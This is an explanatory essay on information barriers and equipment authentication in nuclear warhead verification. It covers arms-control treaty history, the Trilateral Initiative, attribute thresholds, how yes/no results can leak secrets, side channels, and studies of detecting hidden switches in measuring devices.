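# Information barriers and equipment authentication in nuclear warhead verification, with the parallels for AI

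## Why warhead inspectors may not see what they measure

Nuclear warhead verification means checking a government's claims about its warheads. The claim may be that a sealed container holds a real warhead, that workers have taken a warhead apart, or that the plutonium from inside it has left the weapons programme for good. The host owns the item and the site where the check takes place. The inspector, which many documents call the "monitoring party", carries out the check and can be another state or an international agency. The inspector needs evidence of what is in the container, but the host cannot let the inspector learn how the weapon works. Radiation readings are the most direct evidence, but they also reveal a good deal about the weapon's design.

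The usual solution is to put a machine between the detector and the inspector that hides the readings and shows only a yes or a no. The inspector then has to trust a machine that the host has had ample opportunity to alter. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, but there is not yet a treaty to apply their results to.

### Treaties that counted missiles

The Soviet-American and Russian-American arms treaties mostly avoided the problem because they limited the vehicles that carry warheads. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, attribute this to the negotiators' fear of a surprise strike that would disarm one side. A warhead in a storage bunker cannot take part in such a strike, so the negotiators counted missiles, submarines and bombers. They included warheads only through counting rules, which are agreed conventions for how many warheads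 to attribute to each vehicle. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

Satellites and other intelligence were enough to verify the early agreements. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, added on-site inspections. START I, signed in 1991, had a 74-page inspection protocol and limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. New START lowered the warhead limit to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried without learning what was inside them.

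That method fails once a treaty covers warheads in storage or requires their destruction. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that verification must become stricter as arsenals shrink, since a few hidden weapons matter more when few others are left. This seems sound, but *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) points out that treaties have not followed this pattern. START I had elaborate inspections, its 2002 successor had no verification provisions, and New START restored them while setting lower limits on weapons.

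Letting inspectors watch the dismantlement would not solve the problem, because they would see the weapon's design. In most modern weapons, explosives compress a ball of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the "pit", and the pit's explosion sets off a second stage containing fusion fuel. The US Department of Energy counts a warhead as dismantled once workers have separated the high explosives from the nuclear material. At the Pantex plant in Texas, this takes between five days and three weeks, depending on the type of warhead. An inspector waiting outside the room sees one closed container go in and several others come out, and must find a way to tell what each one holds.

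In 1967, the United States tested the trade-off on its own weapons in an exercise called Field Test FT-34. Inspection teams with different degrees of access followed 40 real warheads and 32 fakes through four American plants. Cliff and colleagues report from the declassified results that the inspectors' confidence rose with their access, and the number of classified items exposed to them rose exponentially. A Department of Energy study thirty years later, however, concluded that inspectors could reach moderate confidence in a dismantlement without any exchange of classified information. It also found that it is very difficult to determine whether the object at the start of the process is a genuine warhead, and suggested that inspectors might have to follow each weapon from its deployment site.

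### What a detector gives away

Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, and both pass through the wall of a container. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A high-resolution gamma spectrometer measures these energies, and the resulting spectrum shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions. The proportions distinguish weapons-grade plutonium, which is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, from the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel, which has a larger share of plutonium-240.

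Neutron counts, combined with the isotopic proportions from the gamma spectrum, give an estimate of the plutonium's mass. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously, and each split releases a few neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter registers how many neutrons arrive close together.

The instruments that can tell an inspector whether a container holds a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium measure in far more detail than that question requires. The exact isotopic mix, chemical composition, mass and shape of a weapon part can all be classified. The gamma spectrum also depends on the layers around the plutonium, which absorb low-energy rays more strongly than high-energy ones. A would-be bomb-maker could learn from the precise mass of a modern pit how little plutonium is enough, and a rival nuclear power could learn something about how the weapon works and perhaps where it is weak.

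The host's own secrecy law and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) both stop it from handing over such data. The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these five "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make nuclear weapons (Mayhew, *Verification Is Possible*, 2021). Cliff and colleagues take the ban to apply to sharing data with international agencies too, which is a natural reading because agencies recruit staff from states without nuclear weapons. The ban matters less in a purely American-Russian inspection, where both sides already have the bomb and secrecy law is the main constraint.

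The amount of secrecy a host insists on is partly a political choice and has varied. In the Black Sea Experiments of the late 1980s, the Soviet Union let American scientists from outside government measure an operational warhead on a Soviet naval vessel with their detectors, with nothing hidden. Nobody has repeated the exercise, and Cliff and colleagues doubted in 2010 that any government would still allow it.

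### Barriers, attributes and two kinds of trust

An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that keep measurement data from the inspector and release only an agreed, unclassified result. The inspector sees a green or red light, no matter how precise the detector is.

The light can show the result of either an attribute check or a template comparison. An attribute is a yes/no property of the item, usually whether a measured quantity is above or below an agreed threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template is the recorded signature of an item that both sides accept as genuine, and the machine checks whether the next item matches it. Attributes are easier to agree on because the thresholds can be public, but an object that isn't a weapon can pass. A template is more specific, but it is secret, so somebody has to store it safely, and it is useless if the original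 item was fake.

Certification is the host's process for confirming that the device is safe and reveals no secrets, while authentication is how the inspector confirms that it works as specified and gives true results. *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, a reading list from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, says the barrier should protect the data and still leave the equipment open to both certification and authentication.

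"Authentication" has several meanings in this literature. British government researchers, reporting on their disarmament verification programme in 2005, used "authenticating a warhead" to mean establishing that an object was consistent with its owner's declaration. In computing, the word commonly means checking a user's identity, for instance with a password. Equipment authentication is different from both, and a device can pass it and still be measuring a fake warhead. Some writers also use the word for the host's checks on equipment, which the definitions above call certification. Mayhew, for example, writes that Washington and Moscow would have had to "authenticate" equipment supplied by inspectors, using methods they would not disclose.

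### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative was the first sustained attempt to build such a system for an international inspectorate. Its three parties were the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, launched it in September 1996. After the Cold War, both countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that their armed forces no longer needed. The parties set out to find a way for the agency to confirm that this material stayed out of weapons.

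The IAEA's existing voluntary agreements with the nuclear-weapon states did not suit the Initiative. They let a state withdraw material whenever it wished, and the agency inspected only when it had money to spare. Under the Initiative, a state would choose what to submit but could not later withdraw it, and inspections would be obligatory. The agency's ordinary methods were also unsuitable because they depended on unrestricted measurement.

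A joint working group first had to decide how close to the weapon the inspectors should come. It considered four levels of verification.

| Level | What inspectors would check | The working group's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material already processed until it held no weapon secrets | Too modest, and the processing would cause long delays and high costs |
| 2 | Material still in classified forms, with no attempt to show that it came from a warhead | Difficult but achievable; the group chose this level |
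| 3 | Classified items, with confirmation that they were warheads or warhead parts, including the model | Security and proliferation risks too high |
| 4 | Warheads from the moment they left their missiles or aircraft | Security and proliferation risks too high |

The choice of level two limits what the Initiative can show about disarmament. The agreed system was not designed to identify warheads. Its aim was to lock up plutonium, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that had never been near a weapon could properly have passed. People still often cite the Initiative as the origin of warhead verification, and the barrier it developed has influenced most later work.

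Level two still required measuring secret objects. The working group reviewed every measurement method it could think of, starting with those the IAEA already used in countries without nuclear weapons. According to Cliff and colleagues, it concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. A method accurate enough to tell weapons-grade plutonium from other material also records the properties the host has to hide. The group therefore ruled out direct quantitative measurement and turned to checking three attributes behind an information barrier: whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. It never worked out equivalent attributes for uranium.

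The measurement was to be the first step in a longer process. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes that process based on a seminar with two IAEA veterans of the project, Thomas Shea and Laura Rockwood. After the attribute test, the item would be sealed and kept under surveillance, then sent to a conversion plant and tested again. Inside the plant, out of the inspectors' sight, workers would convert it into a form that contained no secrets, and inspectors would verify the material again when it came out. For the stores, the working group planned its sampling around a rule of thumb that removing about one per cent of the inventory could signal a strategic change.

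In September 2002, after nearly 200 meetings, the three parties ended the work, officially as a success. The working group wrote that it had "found no technical problem that would prevent" the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. It also drafted a legal agreement that Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, still thought could serve as the basis for real agreements. Each state should then have negotiated with the IAEA, but those negotiations never happened.

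The reasons were mostly political. New administrations in Washington and Moscow had other priorities. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked for authority to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. A separate American-Russian deal in 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, drew attention away. The two states also disagreed about what to submit. The Americans wanted to offer whole pits, while the Russians planned to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. The cost was also uncertain. Mayhew mentions an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year, which the parties never adopted. They also had not agreed on when material counted as irreversibly out of military use, or on what would happen if an item failed the test.

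But the claim that no technical problem remained is too generous, because the parties had not found a way for the IAEA to assure itself that nobody had tampered with the equipment. They also had not finally settled who should build it. Shea asked the VCDNP seminar how one party can authenticate the equipment without making it less credible to the others. Mayhew thinks that with more time the parties would probably have solved this problem and their disputes over cost and irreversibility. That may be so, but the evidence from the following years is thin. American and Russian laboratories continued work on the prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. This was progress on certification, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the machine for itself. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how close the Initiative came to an answer,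 because its final report, including the technical annexes, was still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010.

### After New START

No agreement now in force calls for the use of an information barrier. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) noted that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the sides talked, and saw little agreement on what a new treaty would contain. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia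 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the result "woefully insufficient" and urged the five NPT nuclear powers to freeze their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Inspectors could check much of that in the old way, by counting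 what is on each missile, but this method would not verify cuts to the stored stockpile.

The NPT's review conference in May 2026 also ended without agreement, this time over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed similarly, as Goodman (2026) recalls in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*.

Technical work has gone on without a treaty before. Britain and Norway practised warhead inspections together from 2007, and larger partnerships of states followed in the next decade. Mayhew argues that the work should continue even when there is no political will for an agreement, because otherwise no method will be ready when the will returns, and it may fade again before anyone has built one. A United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification should begin work in 2027.

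## What an information barrier releases and what can leak

### From the detector to the light

The Trilateral Initiative never led to an inspection, but it produced designs for the machine. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specified a closely related machine for a plutonium store at Mayak, in Russia.

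The container sits in a shielded enclosure with two kinds of detector. The first is a germanium crystal, which turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. Electronics sort the pulses into about 8,000 energy channels to produce the spectrum that the host needs to hide. The second is a neutron multiplicity counter, which uses tubes filled with helium-3 gas. The pulses from the tubes are merged into a single stream and sent to a timing circuit called a shift register.

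Two small computers, the analysers, reduce all this to a few quantities. The gamma analyser checks for lines characteristic of plutonium, such as those at 646.0 and 658.9 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), and calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The neutron analyser estimates the mass of plutonium-240. The machine needs both results to calculate the total plutonium mass, so it has to hold some secret data in memory for a while. The Trilateral design takes both measurements at once to keep that time short, as *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes.

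The analysers pass their results to a computational block, which compares each one with a stored threshold and reduces it to a pass or a fail. This result is not secret, but the cabinet also holds data that are. The result leaves the cabinet through a data barrier, a simple circuit without software that lets only the agreed signals through, and only outwards. A second data barrier, on the input side, admits only the opening and closing of switches. Outside, the inspector sees a green or red light for each attribute, a light for "measurement complete", and an error light that does not show what went wrong. Secret data never reach the outer barrier directly, so the failure of one part should not be enough to release them.

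In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe a barrier they built that displays a number rather than a yes or no. Their apparatus fires neutrons through the item and times their arrival, which depends on their energy. The circuit counts the pulses that fall in two agreed time windows and discards the rest. One window is set at an energy that a chosen isotope absorbs strongly, and the other is set away from it. One photograph of the device shows a count of 11,699. Random counts of that size vary by about their square root, here 108, so a single reading gives the underlying rate to within about one per cent, which is far more than a green light reveals. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit does not by itself hide any property of the item. They rely on a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the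 beam to do that.

### Where the thresholds sit

The Trilateral design checked three attributes. In August 2000, at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, American laboratories showed Russian officials a machine that checked six. Johnson's *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration* gives the machine's thresholds.

| Attribute | Trilateral design | American demonstration |
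|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Yes | Yes, with characteristic gamma lines significant at five standard deviations |
| Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Plutonium mass | Above a minimum still to be agreed | Above 500 grams |
| Plutonium age | Not measured | Separated from americium before 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | Not measured | Fails only if the item gives off both excess neutrons and a gamma line from oxygen |
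| Symmetry | Not measured | No reading from eight groups of detectors around the container is more than 15 per cent from the average |

The age test works because americium builds up in plutonium over time, so its amount shows when someone last purified the material. The oxide test looks for both extra neutrons and the oxygen line, because the neutrons alone don't show that oxide is present. Alpha particles from plutonium knock extra neutrons out of oxygen, but also out of some other light elements. Johnson's test objects included plates of plutonium-aluminium alloy, which contained no oxide but still emitted extra neutrons. They pass the test because they don't emit the oxygen line.

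Most of these thresholds are deliberately easy to meet. The United States has declassified the fact that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, also cite the declassified figure of 4 kilograms as hypothetically enough plutonium for one nuclear explosive. When an American pit passes a test at 500 grams, the inspector therefore learns nothing about its mass that the United States has not already published. If the threshold were just under the true mass, a pass would come close to revealing that mass.

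A wide margin also protects an honest host from false alarms. Readings vary at random, and MacArthur's specification requires the detectors to be sensitive enough for the expected items to pass with a confidence of three standard deviations. Surrounding material can also lower a reading. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, note that 0.3 millimetres of lead absorbs half the gamma rays at 150 keV, and 5.2 millimetres absorbs half at 600 keV. They prefer to measure the isotopic ratio near 640 keV, where the rays penetrate better and the lines of the two isotopes are so close together that shielding weakens both about equally. No energy region offers the same advantage for measuring mass. Göttsche and Kirchner guess that the designers chose 500 grams so that a warhead behind undeclared shielding would still pass.

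Setting the threshold further from the real value weakens the test, and Göttsche and Kirchner argue that the check loses its relevance if the gap is too large. If the only test were whether the mass exceeded 500 grams, a host with a 4-kilogram pit could put slightly more than 500 grams in the container and keep the rest. The Russian machine that grew out of the Trilateral work required more than 2 kilograms, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues. Yan and Glaser compared seven systems from the United States, Russia, China and a British-Norwegian project, and found no consensus on the exact thresholds. All seven checked the isotopic ratio of plutonium, but only two, both American, covered uranium.

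The result of a threshold test can be classified even when the threshold is public. The US Department of Energy has cleared a 500-gram uranium-235 threshold for use in verification research, but Eckroade notes in *Declassification Determination* that the results of measuring actual weapon components remain classified.

### How much a yes or no can give away

An information barrier that shows one measurement result with a single light releases at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. People often say "one bit" of information barriers in general, but a barrier with six lights can show 64 patterns and so release up to six bits. An inspector who expects all six lights to be green will usually learn much less than that.

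Even a one-bit result can leak a secret. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues modelled an imaginary treaty item that contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wants to hide which of the two the second isotope is. The inspector sees only "valid" or "invalid", depending on whether the gamma count in one energy band falls within an agreed range. The two genuine versions give slightly different counts, about 1,510 and 1,450 a second. With a wide range, the result could still reveal nearly 0.8 of the one bit that the host was protecting.

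That figure is a worst case, which Reinhardt and colleagues found by searching for the prior beliefs that would let an inspector learn the most. If an inspector had already narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with yttrium and a fake with cobalt, the answer to the permitted question, whether the item is genuine, would also reveal the isotope. A narrow enough range cut the leak to very little, but on their figures the machine would then reject roughly 40 per cent or more of genuine items. In general the leak is zero only if the secret and the output are statistically independent, and the mass of a pit is not independent of the result of a test on that mass.

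Repeated tests leak more information, most obviously when the inspector can move the threshold. Suppose a pit's secret mass lies between zero and 8 kilograms and the readings are exact. The inspector first tests whether it is above 4 kilograms, then tests the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Each green or red light halves the interval, so after *n* tests it is 1/2ⁿ of its original width. Ten tests narrow the mass to a range less than 8 grams wide.

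The designs rule this out by fixing thresholds in advance. But Langner and colleagues expected the mass threshold to differ between inventories, and a host with the same type of pit in several inventories would have to check what the combined answers revealed.

Fixing the threshold is not a complete cure, because real readings are noisy. Let *m* be the true mass, *T* the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the readings. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a pass is

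P(pass) = Φ((*m* − *T*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item exactly at the threshold passes half the time. An item that passes 84 per cent of the time over many repeats must be about one standard deviation above the threshold, since Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. With a threshold of 2 kilograms and a standard deviation of 50 grams, that puts its mass at about 2.05 kilograms, and a hundred repeats would be enough to place it with a standard error of about 8 grams. The inspector has to know the size of the noise, but tests on objects that are not secret can supply it. The method fails if the errors are not independent, and a constant bias in the machine would shift the answer.

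Johnson's slides contain a real case of the same effect. The alloy plates had about 12 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of nearly 0.14, so they should have failed the test, which had a threshold of 0.1. But Johnson expected them to pass about 2 per cent of the time because of chance variation in the counts. A 2 per cent pass rate implies that an item's ratio is about two standard deviations above the threshold. The plates were not secret, but anyone who tallied the pass and fail lights for a secret object could have made the same calculation.

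This gives the host another reason to want a wide margin. If the true value is ten standard deviations above the threshold, the light is green every time and repeating the measurement reveals nothing more. At three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 fails by chance, so a store with thousands of identical items would produce a few such failures. A margin wide enough to keep false alarms rare may therefore still be too narrow to prevent this kind of leak.

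The machine cannot easily enforce a limit on repeat measurements because it erases its data after each one and keeps no record of earlier ones, so the limit has to come from the inspection rules. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) calls for an agreed procedure for remeasuring an item after an error, and that procedure would be a sensible place to set the limit.

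A host might also want a figure for the total leak before agreeing to anything. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, define learning as the amount by which a measurement brings the inspector's beliefs closer to the truth. For a secret property Θ and released data *X*, they show that the average learning is

I(Θ; *X*) + D(p_true(*X*) ‖ p₀(*X*)).

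The first term, which they call natural learning, is the mutual information between the secret and the data, or how much one reveals about the other. The host can calculate it without knowing the inspector's beliefs. The second, corrective learning, measures how far the inspector's expectations p₀ were from the true distribution of the data, and the host can only guess at it. Corrective learning can't be negative, so the average leak is at least as large as natural learning. A cautious host would most want an upper limit, but Macdonald and Kemp found no general one. The worst-case figure of Reinhardt and colleagues does set an upper limit, though only within an agreed model of what the container might hold.

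Macdonald and Kemp also simulated 10,000 warheads, with up to 100 measurements of each. On average, the inspector kept learning as measurements accumulated, but more and more slowly. When the host added secret random numbers to the counts, the inspector became steadily more certain of a wrong answer. The average error was 9.5, compared with a typical true value of 40. The simulated inspector saw the full counts, so the results apply more directly to a device like the one Kowitt and colleagues built than to one that shows only a red or green light.

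### Side channels

Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are any routes other than the output that both sides agreed to. Whiteson and MacArthur point to everything else that crosses the barrier, such as the power supply and maintenance work, and to energy that escapes from the equipment as sound, light or radio waves. Electronic circuits, for example, give off faint radio signals that can vary with the data they are processing. Shielded cabinets and filters on the power line block much of this leakage. The item's own radiation also reaches the room, so inspectors may not bring in detectors that the host does not control. Whiteson and MacArthur extend that rule to the film badges that record a person's radiation dose.

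The length of a measurement can also be a side channel. A detector needs roughly a fixed number of counts to reach a given precision, and a source twice as strong supplies them in half the time. If the machine stopped as soon as it had enough data, an inspector with a watch could estimate the strength of the source. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives this as an example of what the host should look for. MacArthur's specification avoids this leak by having the "measurement complete" light come on after a fixed period, whatever is in the container.

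The error light is deliberately vague for a similar reason, since a detailed error message might depend on the item. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only when the barrier was closed and no diagnostic information was available, and that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested a separate display of error codes that only the host could see. This would help with repairs but add another opening in the barrier, and Whiteson and MacArthur wanted as few openings as possible. They also warned that components that are secure on their own can leak information when they interact.

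### What certification checks

During certification, the host checks for all these leaks before it lets the machine near a secret item. Tolk's list begins with emissions tests, in which the host's specialists measure radio waves, sound and high-frequency signals on the cables. *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System* (Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson, 2001) distinguishes continuous signals from those that begin only when triggered, perhaps by an inspector or a transmission from outside the building. A test can miss a triggered signal if nothing sets it off during the test, so the host also has to examine the design and the finished hardware. Hirsch and colleagues think this is easiest if the host builds the machine itself.

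Another concern is the switch between the machine's two modes. The open mode lets inspectors see the full data when the item is not secret, so choosing it by mistake for a secret item would put a secret spectrum on a screen. In the Russian machine, the open mode works only with a container that has visible grooves cut into it. The host must test such a mechanism often and make sure that it cannot carry hidden signals.

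The machine also has to fail safely. In the Trilateral design, a circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power if anyone intrudes while the machine is in its secure mode. This erases the measurement data, which the machine keeps only in volatile memory. The power stays off until someone puts the machine in the open mode and a waiting period has passed. The machine has no hard drives, and its programs are on chips that nobody can rewrite.

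Razinkov and colleagues went further in the Russian version, which wipes its memory at the end of each operating mode and after any unexpected event, including a fire or an emergency shutdown. The power supply controls the shutdown so that the deletion takes place. Hirsch and colleagues say calibration needs separate attention because it is the only time the system writes to memory while taking data. If a secret item were in the chamber during calibration, its data could be stored in memory that the shutdown is meant to preserve.

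The host's task is easier when secret data pass through fewer parts. In the device Kowitt and colleagues built, raw detector pulses exist in only 15 of about 500 components on the processing board. But they have not yet written a certification protocol, and they have not dealt with the detector, its power supply or the cables.

Tolk's last requirement for certification is that only trusted personnel may have unsupervised access to the machine after it passes its test. Otherwise, someone could alter it.

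## Why hiding the data conflicts with trusting the device

Neither side wants the other left alone with the machine once it has done its own check, which is certification for the host and authentication for the inspector. But there is only one machine, and each side thinks the other is the most likely to alter it.

### Two guarantees for one machine

An information barrier has to guarantee both secrecy, meaning that an inspector, however dishonest, learns no more than the agreed result, and soundness, meaning that a host, however dishonest, has only a small probability of getting a fake passed. MacArthur and Wolford (2001), in *Information barriers and authentication*, state much the same criteria. They point out that the need for authentication follows from the definition of a useful barrier, since the inspector gains nothing from a light that might show a false result.

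Both guarantees assume that the machine in the room matches the agreed design. Suppose the agreed design passes a fake with probability ε, and the inspector thinks there is a probability *q* that the host has rigged this particular machine to pass fakes. The chance that a fake gets through is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)ε.

If ε is 1 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, the total is nearly 11 per cent. A better detector lowers ε but doesn't change *q*, so past a certain point the inspector gains more from checking the machine than from improving the detector. The host can calculate the chance of a leak in a similar way.

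MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the host wants total confidence, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence. They think two things reduce this imbalance. Inspections are usually reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position will soon be the inspector at the other side's plant. Either side can also veto a design it dislikes. But a veto is most useful before the treaty is in operation, and reciprocity does not help the IAEA, which has no warheads for anyone to inspect.

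The conflict between secrecy and soundness rests on four premises:

1. Whoever has the last access to the machine can alter it without the other side noticing.
2. The barrier hides the data that would expose a false result.
3. Ordinary testing cannot find a hidden switch, a concealed feature that makes the machine behave correctly under test and falsely in real use.
4. The inspector cannot take the machine away for examination once it has measured a secret item.

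If all four are true and the host has the last access, the inspector cannot tell a genuine machine from a rigged one before, during or after the measurement. If the inspector has the last access, the host has to worry that the inspector added a memory chip or transmitter, and will not let the machine near a warhead. But none of the four has to be true, and most proposed remedies work by making one of them false.

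### The last private look

If the host certifies the machine and the inspector then authenticates it, the inspector could have added something after the host's tests. If the inspector goes first, the host has the same opportunity. Taking more turns doesn't help, because one side still goes last. MacArthur and colleagues expect both sides to insist on "the last private inspection". The inspection needs to be private because a side that tests equipment in front of its rival shows what it can detect, and therefore what it would probably miss.

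New START faced a mild form of this problem. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed neutron detectors only to let the host show that an object it had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. The inspecting country first supplied one example of each model of equipment, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse it. Inspectors could then bring one to three sets to each point of entry, where inspection teams arrive in the country. The host had up to eight hours to examine the sets and could partly dismantle them, as long as it did no damage and the inspectors were present.

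The equipment then stayed in the host's country, in tamper-proof containers that the inspectors provided, and nobody could access it unless both sides were present. An arriving team checked the containers, chose a set and had up to four hours to confirm that it worked. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could use a spare set it had brought, after the host had examined that one too. If both countries agreed, the host could supply the detectors. In that case the inspectors did the dismantling, and the containers still carried the inspectors' seals.

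Under these rules, the host could look inside the equipment but not alone, and the inspectors had the final check, so access no longer gave the host an opportunity to alter it. The earlier START treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had also added an annex on examining and storing radiation detectors. The New START rules went out of use before the treaty expired because Russia suspended its participation on 21 February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* (2024).

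New START was an easy case because the reading was not secret. A non-nuclear object should not raise the neutron count above background, and the inspectors could watch the host take the measurement. The treaty set the threshold for comparison at the average background count plus four times its square root. For an average background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140.

The checks on the detectors were also simple. Two background readings had to agree within 30 per cent of their average, and the sensitivity of an inspectors' detector had to be within 15 per cent of its laboratory value. A counter with a hidden switch could have passed these checks. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes them as functional testing, with little or no attempt to find tampering in the counter's software.

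Between inspections, the arrangement relied on seals. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most existing seals, locks and passwords undetected. That may be too pessimistic about the best seals, but it is reasonable for a device that spends months in a host's building. If they are right, supervising an eight-hour examination protects the equipment for little more than those eight hours.

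Another remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The host may still be the last to have private access to the machines, but it no longer knows which one to rig. MacArthur and colleagues include this step in their proposed six-step procedure.

### What a green light leaves out

MacArthur and colleagues remark that a barrier that is very good at protecting the host's information is equally good at keeping the inspector from seeing anything that might confirm the host's declaration. If the inspector sees only a green light, a cheat can fake the result with a battery and a wire. Faking a full gamma spectrum would require believable counts in thousands of energy channels, with the right lines in the right proportions and the right amount of random scatter.

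More green lights do not help the inspector tell whether the items are genuine and the machine is honest, or the items are fake and the host has rigged the machine to pass them. The light would be green nearly every time in either case. Under Bayes's rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, so even a thousand green lights leave the inspector's odds almost unchanged. An honest machine would occasionally show a false red, but a host that can rig the machine can program it to do that too.

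One way to resolve this conflict is to release more data without revealing the secret. Physical zero-knowledge methods attempt this by arranging the measurement so that the detector never records anything secret. A less ambitious option is to measure a non-secret object in the machine's open mode, so the inspector can judge whether the machine processed the spectrum correctly. This check is good evidence about the secret measurement only if the machine treats both objects the same way.

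### Hidden switches

A hidden switch is designed to make the machine behave differently in a test than in a real inspection. Tolk states that performance testing will not detect one. In the Volkswagen diesel scandal, for example, the cars' software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

Tolk's statement is slightly too strong, because a test can set off the switch by accident. If each random test has a probability *f* of doing so, the probability that *n* independent tests all miss it is

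(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The chance that ten tests all miss a switch that reacts to one test in three is less than 2 per cent, but only if the tests vary in whatever the switch responds to.

Vavrek and colleagues built a system to try this. They connected a sodium iodide gamma detector to a small computer and took 100 half-minute baseline measurements of a caesium-137 source, randomly changing the detector's settings and the computer's clock each time. They then tampered with the system, repeated the same sequence, and looked for spectra that differed from the baseline by more than chance would explain.

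In Vavrek and colleagues' first attack, hidden code duplicated about 10 per cent of the gamma counts, but only between two and three in the afternoon, when the imaginary inspection was due. A host could use such code to hide that a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material was missing. The code was in a software library, so a check of the main program would not have found it. The random clock settings ran from one to four o'clock, and about a third fell within the inspection hour. When the team repeated the sequence, 38 of the 100 spectra crossed the alarm threshold, compared with none on the clean system.

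The second attack detected a fake by its unusual total count, then added or removed counts to bring the total back to normal. The random settings also changed the total count, so they repeatedly triggered the attack's code, and 70 of the 100 spectra raised an alarm. The clean system raised one false alarm, even with a higher threshold to allow for detector drift.

These are good results against the two switches tested, but both had triggers that the random settings happened to cover. A real host would choose both the trigger and the contents of the container, so it could pack the trigger with the fake, perhaps as a particular mixture of weak gamma sources. If the trigger were as hard to guess as a 40-bit number, *f* would be about one in a trillion, and a million random tests would have about one chance in a million of finding the switch.

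Vavrek and colleagues give a simpler example. Code that activates only when the detector registers weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would never react to caesium. They suggest testing with standard uranium and plutonium sources, though this would make the procedure harder to carry out. They also doubt that the method would help much with information barriers, because a barrier releases so little information and designers deliberately give it few settings to vary. In 2024 they still called authentication an open problem in arms control.

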